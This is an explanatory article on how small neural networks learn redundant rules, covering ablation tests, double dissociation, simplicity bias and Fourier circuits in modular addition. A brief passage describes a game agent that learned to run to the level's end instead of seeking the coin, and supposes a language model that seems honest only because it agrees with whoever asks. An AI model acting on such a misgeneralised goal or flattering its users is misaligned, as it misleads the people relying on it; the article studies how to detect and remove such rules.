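# Separating the independent generalisations learned by small neural networks

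## What it means for a network to learn two independent generalisations

A neural network trained on examples can learn more than one way of reaching the right answer. Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, investigate this by training a small network on a task with two solutions and trying to find out whether it has a separate mechanism for each. They use artificial tasks so that they know in advance which solutions the network could learn.

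In 2023, Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky, then in a research training programme on AI alignment, made small grey images that each blend a handwritten digit with a coarse grid of black and white squares. Every grid pattern has a label from 0 to 9, and they only blended digits with patterns that had the same label, so a 7 always appears with a pattern labelled 7. A network can therefore label every image from the digit alone, or from the pattern alone if it has memorised the patterns. The classifier they studied, which had some extra training on digits and patterns separately, could label a digit or a pattern shown by itself.

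### Networks, weights and training

A simple network consists of layers of neurons. For any given input each neuron holds one number, its activation. In an image classifier the first layer's activations are the brightnesses of the pixels, and the last layer has one neuron per label, the most active of which gives the answer. Every neuron in between adds up the activations of the layer before, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total through a fixed curve. In the notation of Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, a chapter on what damaged networks can teach psychologists about damaged brains, this is

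$$\text{Sum}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\text{Prev}_j, \qquad \text{Out}_i = f(\text{Sum}_i),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ and $f$ is the curve, or activation function. Bullinaria uses an S-shaped curve. Another common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are over a set of examples. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increases. Training starts from random weights and moves each one many times, by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\partial E/\partial w_{ij}$, where $E$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The experimenter chooses the data, the layers and the loss, but not the rule the network learns.

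A network with 10,000 weights can be treated as a point in a 10,000-dimensional weight space, and any change to the weights moves that point in some direction. Similarly, the activations of a layer of 100 neurons are a point in a 100-dimensional activation space. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin of such a space.

### Regularities and the rules a network learns from them

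A regularity is a pattern in the training data that predicts the right answer. A generalisation is a rule the network learns from a regularity and applies to new inputs. The blended images contain two regularities because the digit and the grid each predict the label. If the network learns a rule from each, and either rule alone is enough to predict the label, the two generalisations are redundant. Most real cases are less clear-cut. For example, a dog's snout and ears both carry information about its breed, but either one alone may not be enough to identify it.

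Bullinaria trained a network to turn spellings into sounds. Extra training on "dint" lowered the network's error on "tint", because both words required the same weight changes, while extra training on "pint" raised it. Across a whole training set, consistent weight changes add up and inconsistent ones cancel, so the network learns regularities first. But the weight changes shrink towards zero as the errors shrink. A network that already labels the blended images perfectly by their digits has almost no gradient left from which to learn the patterns. It is therefore unclear whether a network will learn a second rule that its task does not require.

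The question matters because two rules that agree throughout training can disagree afterwards. Accuracy on the ordinary blended images, called the mixed set, cannot distinguish the digit rule from the pattern rule because both cues agree in those images. Distinguishing the rules requires two other kinds of test data. Pure sets contain only digits or only patterns, and conflict sets combine cues that disagree, such as a 3 over the pattern for 8.

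The same ambiguity has misled a game-playing agent. In CoinRun, a platform game, the player must dodge enemies and reach a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result and a remedy: an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. A designer can use this remedy only after noticing the ambiguity. The agent's behaviour also shows only which rule it followed, not whether its network contained components of the other.

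Vaintrob and Rimsky had graver cases in mind. A language model might appear honest because it holds to what is generally agreed, or because it agrees with whoever is asking. If the two rules had separate machinery, one could break the unwanted rule and keep the other, rather than train against its symptoms on examples that resemble the old ones. They asked three things:

1. Do useful networks learn several generalisations at once, in a single training run?
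2. If so, can an experimenter tune each one alone, and does each have its own machinery running in parallel with the other's?
3. Is there a general recipe for finding that machinery when the experimenter can supply labelled guesses about the rules, such as a set of pure digits? Does one exist when the experimenter can supply none?

They answered yes to all three questions, for small networks chosen to suit the purpose. The unlabelled half of the third question is by far the hardest, because the experimenter starts with one working network and doesn't know which rules to look for.

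### Spread out is not the same as inseparable

The second and third questions concern parts. A part is whatever a method separates out as carrying one generalisation, and it may consist of neurons, weights, directions in weight space or a subspace of activations. A circuit is a part whose computation someone has worked out step by step. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a circuit as a piece of the network's wiring diagram, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They warn that a circuit someone finds may be only one of several doing the same job, which is the situation that redundant rules create.

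Ablating a part of a network means removing or damaging it to see what the network can no longer do. The crudest method sets the part's activations to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs, and counterfactual ablation replaces them with their values on a different input, such as an image of another digit. Zeros and averages can be values that the later layers never received in training, so accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to the part's function. Counterfactual ablation largely avoids that problem, but it gives the later layers misleading information rather than none. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all three methods on a language model with 32 billion parameters. Counterfactual ablation reduced accuracy the most, as one would expect, but the same abilities declined together under all three methods.

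Single neurons are the obvious parts to ablate, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so changing one affects the network's behaviour on all of them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network's computations can be separable even when its individual neurons are not specialised.

Two neurons are enough to show why. Suppose a layer holds two quantities, the evidence $a$ that the digit gives for the label 7 and the evidence $b$ that the pattern gives for it. In the tidiest arrangement neuron 1 has activation $a$ and neuron 2 has activation $b$. Now rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees, so that the activations become

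$$n_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both neurons now respond to both cues. The next layer can still recover $a$ as $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b$ as $(n_1-n_2)/\sqrt2$, so the network's answers stay the same if that layer's weights are adjusted to match. Let $a=4$ and $b=2$. Setting neuron 1 to zero changes the recovered digit evidence from 4 to 1 and the recovered pattern evidence from 2 to −1, which harms both rules. If the experimenter instead removes the direction in which the two neurons rise together, the digit evidence drops to 0 and the pattern evidence remains 2. The two computations are therefore still separable, but not by removing individual neurons. In a layer of a hundred neurons, a rotation can spread two independent computations across all of them.

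This also happens outside arithmetic. Saha and colleagues trained networks with a smooth S-shaped activation function on a set of cognitive tasks. For two tasks that share no computation, ablating rotated subspaces separated the tasks on the study's scoring index, but ablating the most specialised neurons did not.

Activations can be rotated freely only in some layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that any invertible mixing of activations leaves a network unchanged if the following weights undo it. This works when the next step is another weighted sum, but when an activation function acts on each neuron separately, mixing the neurons beforehand changes the result. In such layers single neurons are special directions, and training may favour features (properties of the input that the network represents) that line up with them, though often the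 features still do not.

Superposition is a more serious obstacle. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does the model little harm because rare features seldom occur together. But an experimenter who removes one of the five directions also removes part of the others, and rotating the axes cannot prevent this because a plane has only two axes for the five features.

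A solution is modular if an experimenter can ablate its generalisations separately. A claim of modularity needs to specify the level at which this holds, which may be neurons, subspaces of activations or directions in weight space. A solution is distributed if a rule extends over many neurons or weights. The rotated pair above is distributed at the level of neurons and modular at the level of subspaces. A solution can also be concentrated in a few neurons without being modular, as when two rules depend on the same three neurons and no ablation separates them.

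### Independence as double dissociation

Neurologists' test for whether two functions are separable also applies to neural networks. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard form of this test, which is called a double dissociation. If one brain lesion impairs function 1 but not function 2, and another lesion impairs function 2 but not function 1, the two areas are relatively independent. In the textbook example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

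In a network, the equivalent of a lesion is an ablation. Suppose a method proposes that part A of the network implements the digit rule and part B implements the pattern rule. The accuracies below are invented.

| Invented accuracies | Digits alone | Patterns alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 95% | 95% |
| Part A ablated | 12% | 93% |
| Part B ablated | 94% | 11% |

With ten labels, guessing scores 10%, so each ablation has nearly destroyed one rule and hardly affected the other, which means the parts are independent. The test has to use pure sets because accuracy on the blended images might barely change after either ablation, as the remaining rule would still give the right answer.

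Suppose instead that ablating part A had given 12% on digits and 40% on patterns. Part A would then contain something that the pattern rule also needs. The two rules may share that part of the network, or the method may have included too much in part A. A failed test is evidence against only one proposed cut at one level, as the rotated neurons show, so another cut may still succeed.

Both ablations are necessary because one rule may be more fragile than the other. Bullinaria found that random damage to a network destroys irregular mappings before regular ones, even though no part of the network is reserved for either. A crossover, where each lesion favours a different task, can also mislead if it is weak. For example, light damage might leave two tasks at 80% and 60%, and heavier damage might leave them at 20% and 40% (again invented). Both tasks could still draw on a single resource and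 decline at different rates. The table above rules out that explanation. Digit accuracy is far lower after ablating A than after ablating B, so A would have to be the heavier damage, but pattern accuracy would require B to be the heavier.

Chance is harder to rule out, particularly in small networks. In Bullinaria's networks with 30 hidden neurons, many single connections contributed more to an output neuron than the sum of all its inputs, because large contributions of opposite sign cancelled. Removing one of these connections could therefore shift the result in either direction. With 100 hidden neurons, very few connections had this much influence, and the apparent double dissociations generally became single ones as networks grew. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes such results to the tails of a bell curve, since some pairs of lesions will look like a double dissociation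 if a single-mechanism network is damaged often enough. An experimenter who tries hundreds of ablations and reports the best pair runs the same risk, and needs fresh test data and repeated training runs to guard against it.

Even a genuine double dissociation doesn't show that two abilities use entirely separate parts of a network. In 1995 David Plaut damaged a network that had learned to read 40 words by way of their meanings. Cutting the connections from the spelling input mainly harmed abstract words, while cutting those to a group of units that cleaned up the meanings mainly harmed concrete ones. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but each relied more heavily on one. Bullinaria thinks the only real disagreement here is over the word "module". The question matters in practice for the digit-and-pattern network, because both rules could depend on the same early layer for detecting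 edges. The table above would look the same as long as neither ablation touched that layer.

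## Building a task with separable regularities and checking what was learned

Testing a method for separating rules requires a network that has learned more than one. The surest way to get such a network is to build several regularities into its training data. Researchers use four main designs, which differ in whether the network must learn every rule to do the task and in whether the rules ever compete.

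### Four designs

The digit-and-pattern images use redundant cues, either of which gives the right answer. The training images in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) have three equally valid cues, the colour, shape and size of an object. Of the four designs, only the one with redundant cues can produce redundant generalisations, and after training the experimenter can test the network on inputs where the cues disagree. But the network needs only one rule to reach a low training loss, so it may never learn another.

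An experimenter can remove that risk by giving one network several outputs, each reporting a different property of the input. The outputs share the earlier layers, and the loss stays high until all of them are right. But the rules then compute different things, so none can replace another. Some may also be easier to detect inside the network than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that represented some properties more strongly than others even after learning them all. This is partly because networks learn simple properties first. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training on the hard property beforehand narrows the gap, but learning order doesn't explain all of it. A method that looks for the largest patterns in the activations could therefore find an easy rule and miss a hard one that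 works just as well.

In the hidden-factor design, the experimenter runs several independent random processes and merges their outputs into one stream of symbols for the network to predict. To predict well, the network must keep track of every process. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) compares two ways of doing so. For ten processes with two hidden states each, a joint representation needs a probability for every combination of states, or $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$ independent numbers, while a factored representation needs one number per process, or ten in all. If the processes are independent, both representations give the same predictions, and the experimenter can work out in advance what each would look like in activation space. A later section describes an experiment with five processes. However, each process carries information that the others lack, so this design can't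 show whether a network will learn a rule it doesn't need in order to predict well.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines hundreds of small subtasks in one dataset, called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of control bits followed by a string of task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and it selects the subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed subset of the task bits, and the correct answer is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. For example, if control bit 2 is 1 and subtask 2 uses task bits 2 and 7, the answer is 0 when those two bits match and 1 when they differ, whatever the other task bits are.

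Their main experiment had 500 subtasks, each using 3 of 100 task bits. Subtask $i$ appeared with a frequency proportional to $i^{-1.4}$, which made the first about 6,000 times as common as the last. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Because the drops came at different times, the total loss fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that, on a related parity task, the fall in total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median fall for a single skill. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that a network is learning only one thing. The design is limited because each input needs a single skill, which the control bit identifies, so two skills never give conflicting answers for the same input.

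### The digit-and-pattern network

To make their patterns, Vaintrob and Rimsky generated random 6×6 grids, gave each one a random label, and enlarged it to 28×28 pixels, the size of the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then averaged each pattern $p$ pixel by pixel with a digit $d$ that had the same label:

$$x = \frac{d+p}{2}, \qquad \text{label}(d)=\text{label}(p).$$

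If black is 0 and white is 1, a stroke of the digit has brightness 1 over a white cell and 0.5 over a black one. A white cell with no stroke over it also has brightness 0.5. A single grey pixel could therefore come from either cue, so the network has to use larger shapes.

Handwritten 7s resemble each other, so a network can apply a digit rule to handwriting it has never seen. The patterns have random labels, so the network has to memorise each label, and no network could label a new pattern better than chance. The pattern rule can generalise only to familiar patterns combined with unfamiliar digits, so a test on pure patterns has to reuse the patterns from training.

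They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, on mixed images only. It reached about 95% accuracy on the mixed set and over 50% on each pure set, where guessing scores 10%. A network with only the digit rule would have scored about 10% on patterns, so this one had learned something of both rules. It is less certain that the rules were redundant. The network might have reached 95% by adding up two half-reliable rules, in which case the task required both.

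On the other hand, the pure scores may understate the strength of both rules, because pure images are unlike anything in the training data. A digit shown by itself at normal brightness has twice the contrast that it had in a mixed image. It also has a plain black background instead of the grid that was in every training image, and that background may itself favour some labels. Suppose the network adds up digit evidence and pattern evidence for each label, and a black background contributes 3 units to the label 4 and nothing to the others. If a handwritten 7 gives the label 7 only 2 units more than the label 4, the network will output 4, even though its digit rule favoured the right label. A high pure score is therefore much easier to interpret than a low one, which can mean either a weak rule or a good rule applied to a strange input.

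For the later experiments, including the ablation of each rule, Vaintrob and Rimsky used a version of the network with extra training on the pure sets. It had high accuracy on all three sets, which gave a cleaner measure of each rule. From some quick checks, they thought the network trained only on mixed images behaved similarly. Still, the main evidence that the two rules can be separated comes from a network trained directly on each, not from the one that gave evidence that both arise without such training.

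### Reading pure and conflict sets

The experimenter scores each answer on a conflict set twice, once by the digit and once by the pattern. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends this procedure and explains that accuracy should be high for the cue the network learned and close to chance for the others. This is correct if the experimenter pairs the cues at random, since with ten labels the cues will agree one time in ten. If the set contains only examples where the cues disagree, a network that follows the digit will score close to zero by the pattern.

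The scores in this table are invented. All four networks score 95% on mixed images, and the conflict set contains only disagreements.

| What the network learned | Digits alone | Patterns alone | Conflict set, scored by digit | Conflict set, scored by pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the digit rule | 95% | 10% | 95% | 1% |
| Both rules, digit stronger | 95% | 90% | 88% | 9% |
| Both rules, equally strong | 95% | 95% | 48% | 48% |
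| One rule that needs both cues together | 15% | 15% | 12% | 12% |

The networks in the first two rows both follow the digit on conflict images, and only the pure patterns show that the second network also has a pattern rule. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes the same point about photographs. A conflict test measures which cue dominates when shape and texture disagree, but the other cue may still be present in the intermediate layers. In the last row, the conflict set helps interpret the low pure scores, which could have come from unfamiliar inputs. Conflict images have the same contrast and background as the training images, and a network with two working rules would usually give one of the two labels.

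Researchers often reduce a conflict test to a single ratio, and this can hide a lot. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual formula for shape and texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where each $N$ counts the answers that match that cue. Answers that match neither cue drop out. A network that gives 600 shape answers and 400 texture answers on 1,000 images has a shape bias of 60%, and so does one that gives 30 and 20 and gets the other 950 wrong by both standards. The images can be faulty too. In the best-known set, the texture taken from one object also carries some of its contours, as *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out. Random grids do not have this problem because they contain no trace of a digit.

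The experimenter can also replace a cue with the same cue from a randomly chosen example, rather than removing it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses this test. If randomising cue S reduces a network's accuracy to chance and randomising everything else has no effect, the network relies on S alone. Each part of the input still resembles the training data. But with ten labels, a random cue usually points to a wrong one, so it can override a weaker rule that works perfectly well by itself. Pure sets avoid this conflict but use less familiar inputs, so it makes sense to run both tests.

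The outcome of a conflict also depends on how strong each cue is in the test image. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore tested each network on a 30-by-30 grid of cue values, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. They measured how much more closely the answers followed one cue than the other, then subtracted the same measure for the best possible classifier, because even that classifier would give some weight to a weaker cue.

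A further test looks for information that the network holds but does not use. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) freezes every layer except the last, retrains that layer on data where the cues are no longer correlated, and measures how well the network then predicts from each cue. Accurate prediction from a cue shows that it is easy to read from the last hidden layer, but not that the network had a rule for it, because the original answers may never have depended on that information.

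### When only the easier cue gets learned

The main way a redundant-cue experiment can fail is for the network to learn only the easier cue, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of this bias. They measured a cue's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify by that cue alone. Their simplest cue was a number between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. In a "five-slab" cue, the two classes alternate across five regions along a line, so separating them takes four thresholds.

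One of their datasets had a single linear cue and 49 five-slab cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They measured performance by AUC, which scores how well a network's outputs rank one class above the other (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). Randomising the linear cue reduced the AUC to 0.5. Randomising all the slab cues together left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the outputs. The result was the same with 249 complex cues. The networks could learn slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear cue was absent.

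Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset has a handwritten digit above a small photograph from CIFAR, a standard collection. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. Four well-known image networks all classified the images by the digit alone, although GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs.

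The shrinking gradient described in the previous section would explain these results: once the easy cue classifies the training set, there is little error left to learn from. More surprisingly, the bias can persist even when the easy cue misclassifies some examples. In another experiment, the linear cue could predict only 95% of labels, while each seven-slab cue could predict all of them. The networks still used the linear cue alone and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was above 98%, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a better rule.

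Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, obtained the second rule by changing the training. Their network has a shared body and two output layers, or heads, and both heads learn to label the training data. The experimenters also supply unlabelled images in which the cues vary independently, so that a 0 may appear above a truck. An extra loss term penalises any statistical dependence between the answers $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ that the two heads give on those images:

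$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\big).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when the two heads' answers are independent. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work, because the second head could use the same cue as the first and always give the opposite answer.

On MNIST-CIFAR, standard training scored no better than 50% when the digit and photograph were no longer correlated, while the better of the two heads scored over 75%. One labelled image on which the heads disagreed was enough to choose between them. Lee and colleagues also trained on photographs of birds in which the background always matched the type of bird. On the worst combination of bird and background, their method scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained separately in the standard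 way.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) instead trained networks in successive rounds with projected gradient descent, which restricts how training can move the weights. The middle layers of networks from late rounds contained substantially more information about the photographs than those from early rounds. In a harder image test, though, combinations of these networks did no better than combinations of ordinary ones. Methods like these can produce a network that contains a second rule, but they cannot show that ordinary training would have produced it. In Lee and colleagues' case, the loss also pushes the two rules apart, so finding them separate afterwards would be unsurprising.

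### When a network learns both

Ordinary training can find the second rule if the easy cue is sometimes wrong. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on strings of bits with a complex "core" cue that always matched the label and a simpler "spurious" cue that usually did. In one experiment the core cue was the parity of ten bits, the spurious cue was the parity of four others, and they agreed 90% of the time. A network with 100 hidden neurons learned both. Its neurons divided into one group that concentrated on the spurious bits and another on the core bits, and it kept the simple rule after learning the complex one. Even with 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the core cue perfectly. This result may differ from Shah and colleagues' because Qiu and colleagues supplied fresh examples throughout training, so their networks could not memorise the exceptions.

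Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when the change happens. They compare a trained network with an ideal compressor, which chooses the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to make up for the rule's imperfect predictions. It follows that a complex rule replaces a simple one when $N$ exceeds

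$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}}-D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch to it comes at 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits that also carried a watermark, which the networks could use only by memorising many patterns. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched cues in the order the theory predicts.

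When both cues are perfect, the denominator is zero, so the theory predicts that no amount of data will justify the complex rule, let alone keeping both. The digit-and-pattern network should therefore have learned only one rule. Vaintrob and Rimsky took the existence of redundant rules as evidence that networks don't simply prefer the simplest solution. But their network was right on only about 95% of mixed images, so each rule may have corrected some of the other's errors, which would justify keeping both under the theory. Their result would be stronger evidence against the theory if either rule had scored close to 100% alone.

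The training algorithm also affects which cues a network learns. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the cue with the larger gradient is learned faster. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with SGD, which is gradient descent on small random batches of data. In one experiment, training images of 0 had a red patch and training images of 1 and 2 had a green patch. When the colours were swapped for the test, the SGD network scored 66.6% and the Adam network scored 86%.

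They also ran MNIST-CIFAR with a digit that matched the label only 95% of the time. These are the accuracies on the worst group of images:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and photographs both present | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit half replaced with black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

The scores in the middle row, which is a pure set, are surprisingly low, since guessing between two labels gives 50%. The black half probably pushes most images towards the same label. The network then gets nearly all of one class right and nearly all of the other wrong, so the worst-group score falls towards zero whatever the network has learned about photographs. The last row shows that the SGD network held a good deal of information about the photographs, although the pure set alone would have suggested that it held almost none.

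A newer optimiser, Muon, may weaken the bias further. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that in simple linear networks, gradient descent learns the components of a task one after another, starting with the strongest, while an idealised version of Muon learns them at the same speed. That might help an experimenter who wants a network to learn two rules, although the paper warns that such training could increase reliance on misleading cues.

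More data doesn't always help. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained plain layered networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models, on datasets whose cues are all parities. He set how reliable each cue was and made cues harder to learn by adding bits. One dataset had five easy cues, each right 60% of the time, and a sixth that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally failed to use the perfect cue when it was 10 bits or longer. An unlimited supply of fresh examples improved the plain networks but often made the transformers worse. Paren attributes the transformers' worse results to slower training. In a separate test with a single perfect cue and a fixed number of training steps, transformers learned 16-bit parities from 8,000 repeated examples but failed beyond 10 bits when every example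 was new. The two architectures had different sizes and training settings, so the comparison between them is rough.

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's predictivity, meaning how often it gives the right label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They found that a network can rely on a sufficiently available cue even when another is more predictive. For example, an image network given a coloured circle and a coloured square tended to classify by the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. A task meant to produce two rules should therefore use cues that are about equally easy to learn as well as equally predictive. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes estimating how easily a cue is learned in real datasets by measuring how closely the labels it gives match the functions that the network fits fastest. Vaintrob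 and Rimsky likewise expect redundant rules only when the cues are roughly equal in difficulty. Their digits and grids are spread over the same image at equal weight, but it is hard to say in advance whether memorising random grids is about as hard as recognising handwriting.

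## A worked case: the parallel circuits in modular addition

The digit and pattern rules may not be equally hard to learn. Addition modulo a prime number avoids this problem. Small networks learn it with several parallel circuits, and no circuit is inherently harder to learn than another, because renaming the numbers turns any circuit into any other. Researchers also know what each circuit computes, step by step.

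The sum of $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$ is the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $p$. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 6 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The network receives $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. It gives each of the $p$ possible answers a score, and its answer is the one with the highest score.

### Adding on a circle

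The numbers 0 to $p-1$ can sit evenly spaced around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi a/p$. Adding $b$ then means turning by the angle of $b$, and a full turn returns to the start, just as modular addition returns to 0 after $p-1$. The numbers can also go around in larger steps. On the circle of frequency $k$, $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. With $p=7$ and $k=2$, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. This is the frequency-1 circle with each number $a$ renamed $4a$ modulo 7. Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give mirror images of the same circle, so there are $(p-1)/2$ different circles, or three when $p=7$.

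Call the angles of the two inputs $s = w_k a$ and $t = w_k b$. A circuit for frequency $k$ starts from their sines and cosines and combines them:

$$\cos(s+t) = \cos s\,\cos t - \sin s\,\sin t,$$
$$\sin(s+t) = \sin s\,\cos t + \cos s\,\sin t.$$

It then compares the result with the position of each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(s+t)\cos(w_k c) + \sin(s+t)\sin(w_k c).$$

A network can easily make the comparison because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers for each answer $c$, so they can serve as output weights. The products in the first two lines need a nonlinear step. The final cosine is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and smaller for every other $c$, so in exact arithmetic one circle is enough for every sum. A network with several circles adds up their scores.

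These are the scores for 3 + 6 modulo 7, with totals rounded after adding:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.223 | 0.623 | **1** | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.901 | −0.223 | **1** | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.123 | 0.401 | **2** | 0.401 | −1.123 | −0.277 | −0.277 |
| All three frequencies | −0.5 | −0.5 | **3** | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

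Frequency 1 and frequency 2 each give the right answer a margin of 0.377 over the best wrong one when used alone. Together they give it a margin of 1.60. Doubling the strength of frequency 1 would also raise the top score to 2, but the margin would be only 0.75. The pair does better because the two frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. Frequency 1 gives high scores to 1 and 3, which are next to the right answer, 2, on its circle, while frequency 2 gives high scores to 5 and 6.

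The margin matters because the network's loss depends on the probability of the right answer. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The answer 2 gets a probability of 46% with frequency 1 at double strength, compared with 59% with both frequencies at normal strength.

The advantage is much greater with larger primes. When $p=113$, neighbours on a circle are so close together that a single frequency has a margin of only 0.0015. The frequency-14 circle gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, but the frequency-35 circle gives it −0.990. The five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, equally weighted, have a margin of about 2.41, more than 1,500 times that of a single circle.

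### Finding the circles in a trained network

Those five frequencies come from a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained on 30% of the $113^2$ possible sums (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The transformer quickly memorised the training sums but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

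The network represents each number $n$ by a vector $E_n$ of 128 learned values, its embedding. A Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency the embeddings contain:

$$F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{p-1} e^{-2\pi i k n/p}\, E_n.$$

$F_k$ is large if the values in the embeddings rise and fall $k$ times as $n$ goes from 0 to $p-1$. Its real and imaginary parts are two directions in embedding space. Projecting the embeddings onto the plane spanned by these directions shows the numbers arranged in a circle if the network uses frequency $k$; otherwise, the points lie near the centre.

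Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings used only six of the 56 frequencies to any significant degree, and that the later layers used five of those six. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, each used three or four frequencies, which differed between networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, also use a small set of frequencies, so the pattern is not limited to transformers.

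They then removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss. Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Only the five frequencies kept in the scores | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Only the ten directions that carry them kept in the hidden layer | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Those ten directions removed from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

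The ten directions are a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only these frequencies in the scores lowered the loss, so the rest of the scores was slightly harmful. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

Deleting a frequency from the scores doesn't test whether its circuit is independent, because Fourier components are separate by construction and removing one always leaves the others unchanged, however the network produced them. The neurons are better evidence. Of the 512 in the hidden layer, 433 each responded almost entirely to one frequency, and they fell into groups whose output weights contained only that frequency. Removing the 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14 should therefore eliminate that frequency and leave the other circuits largely intact, which would make the solution close to modular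 even at the level of neurons. A later section describes attempts to break one circuit by changing the weights instead.

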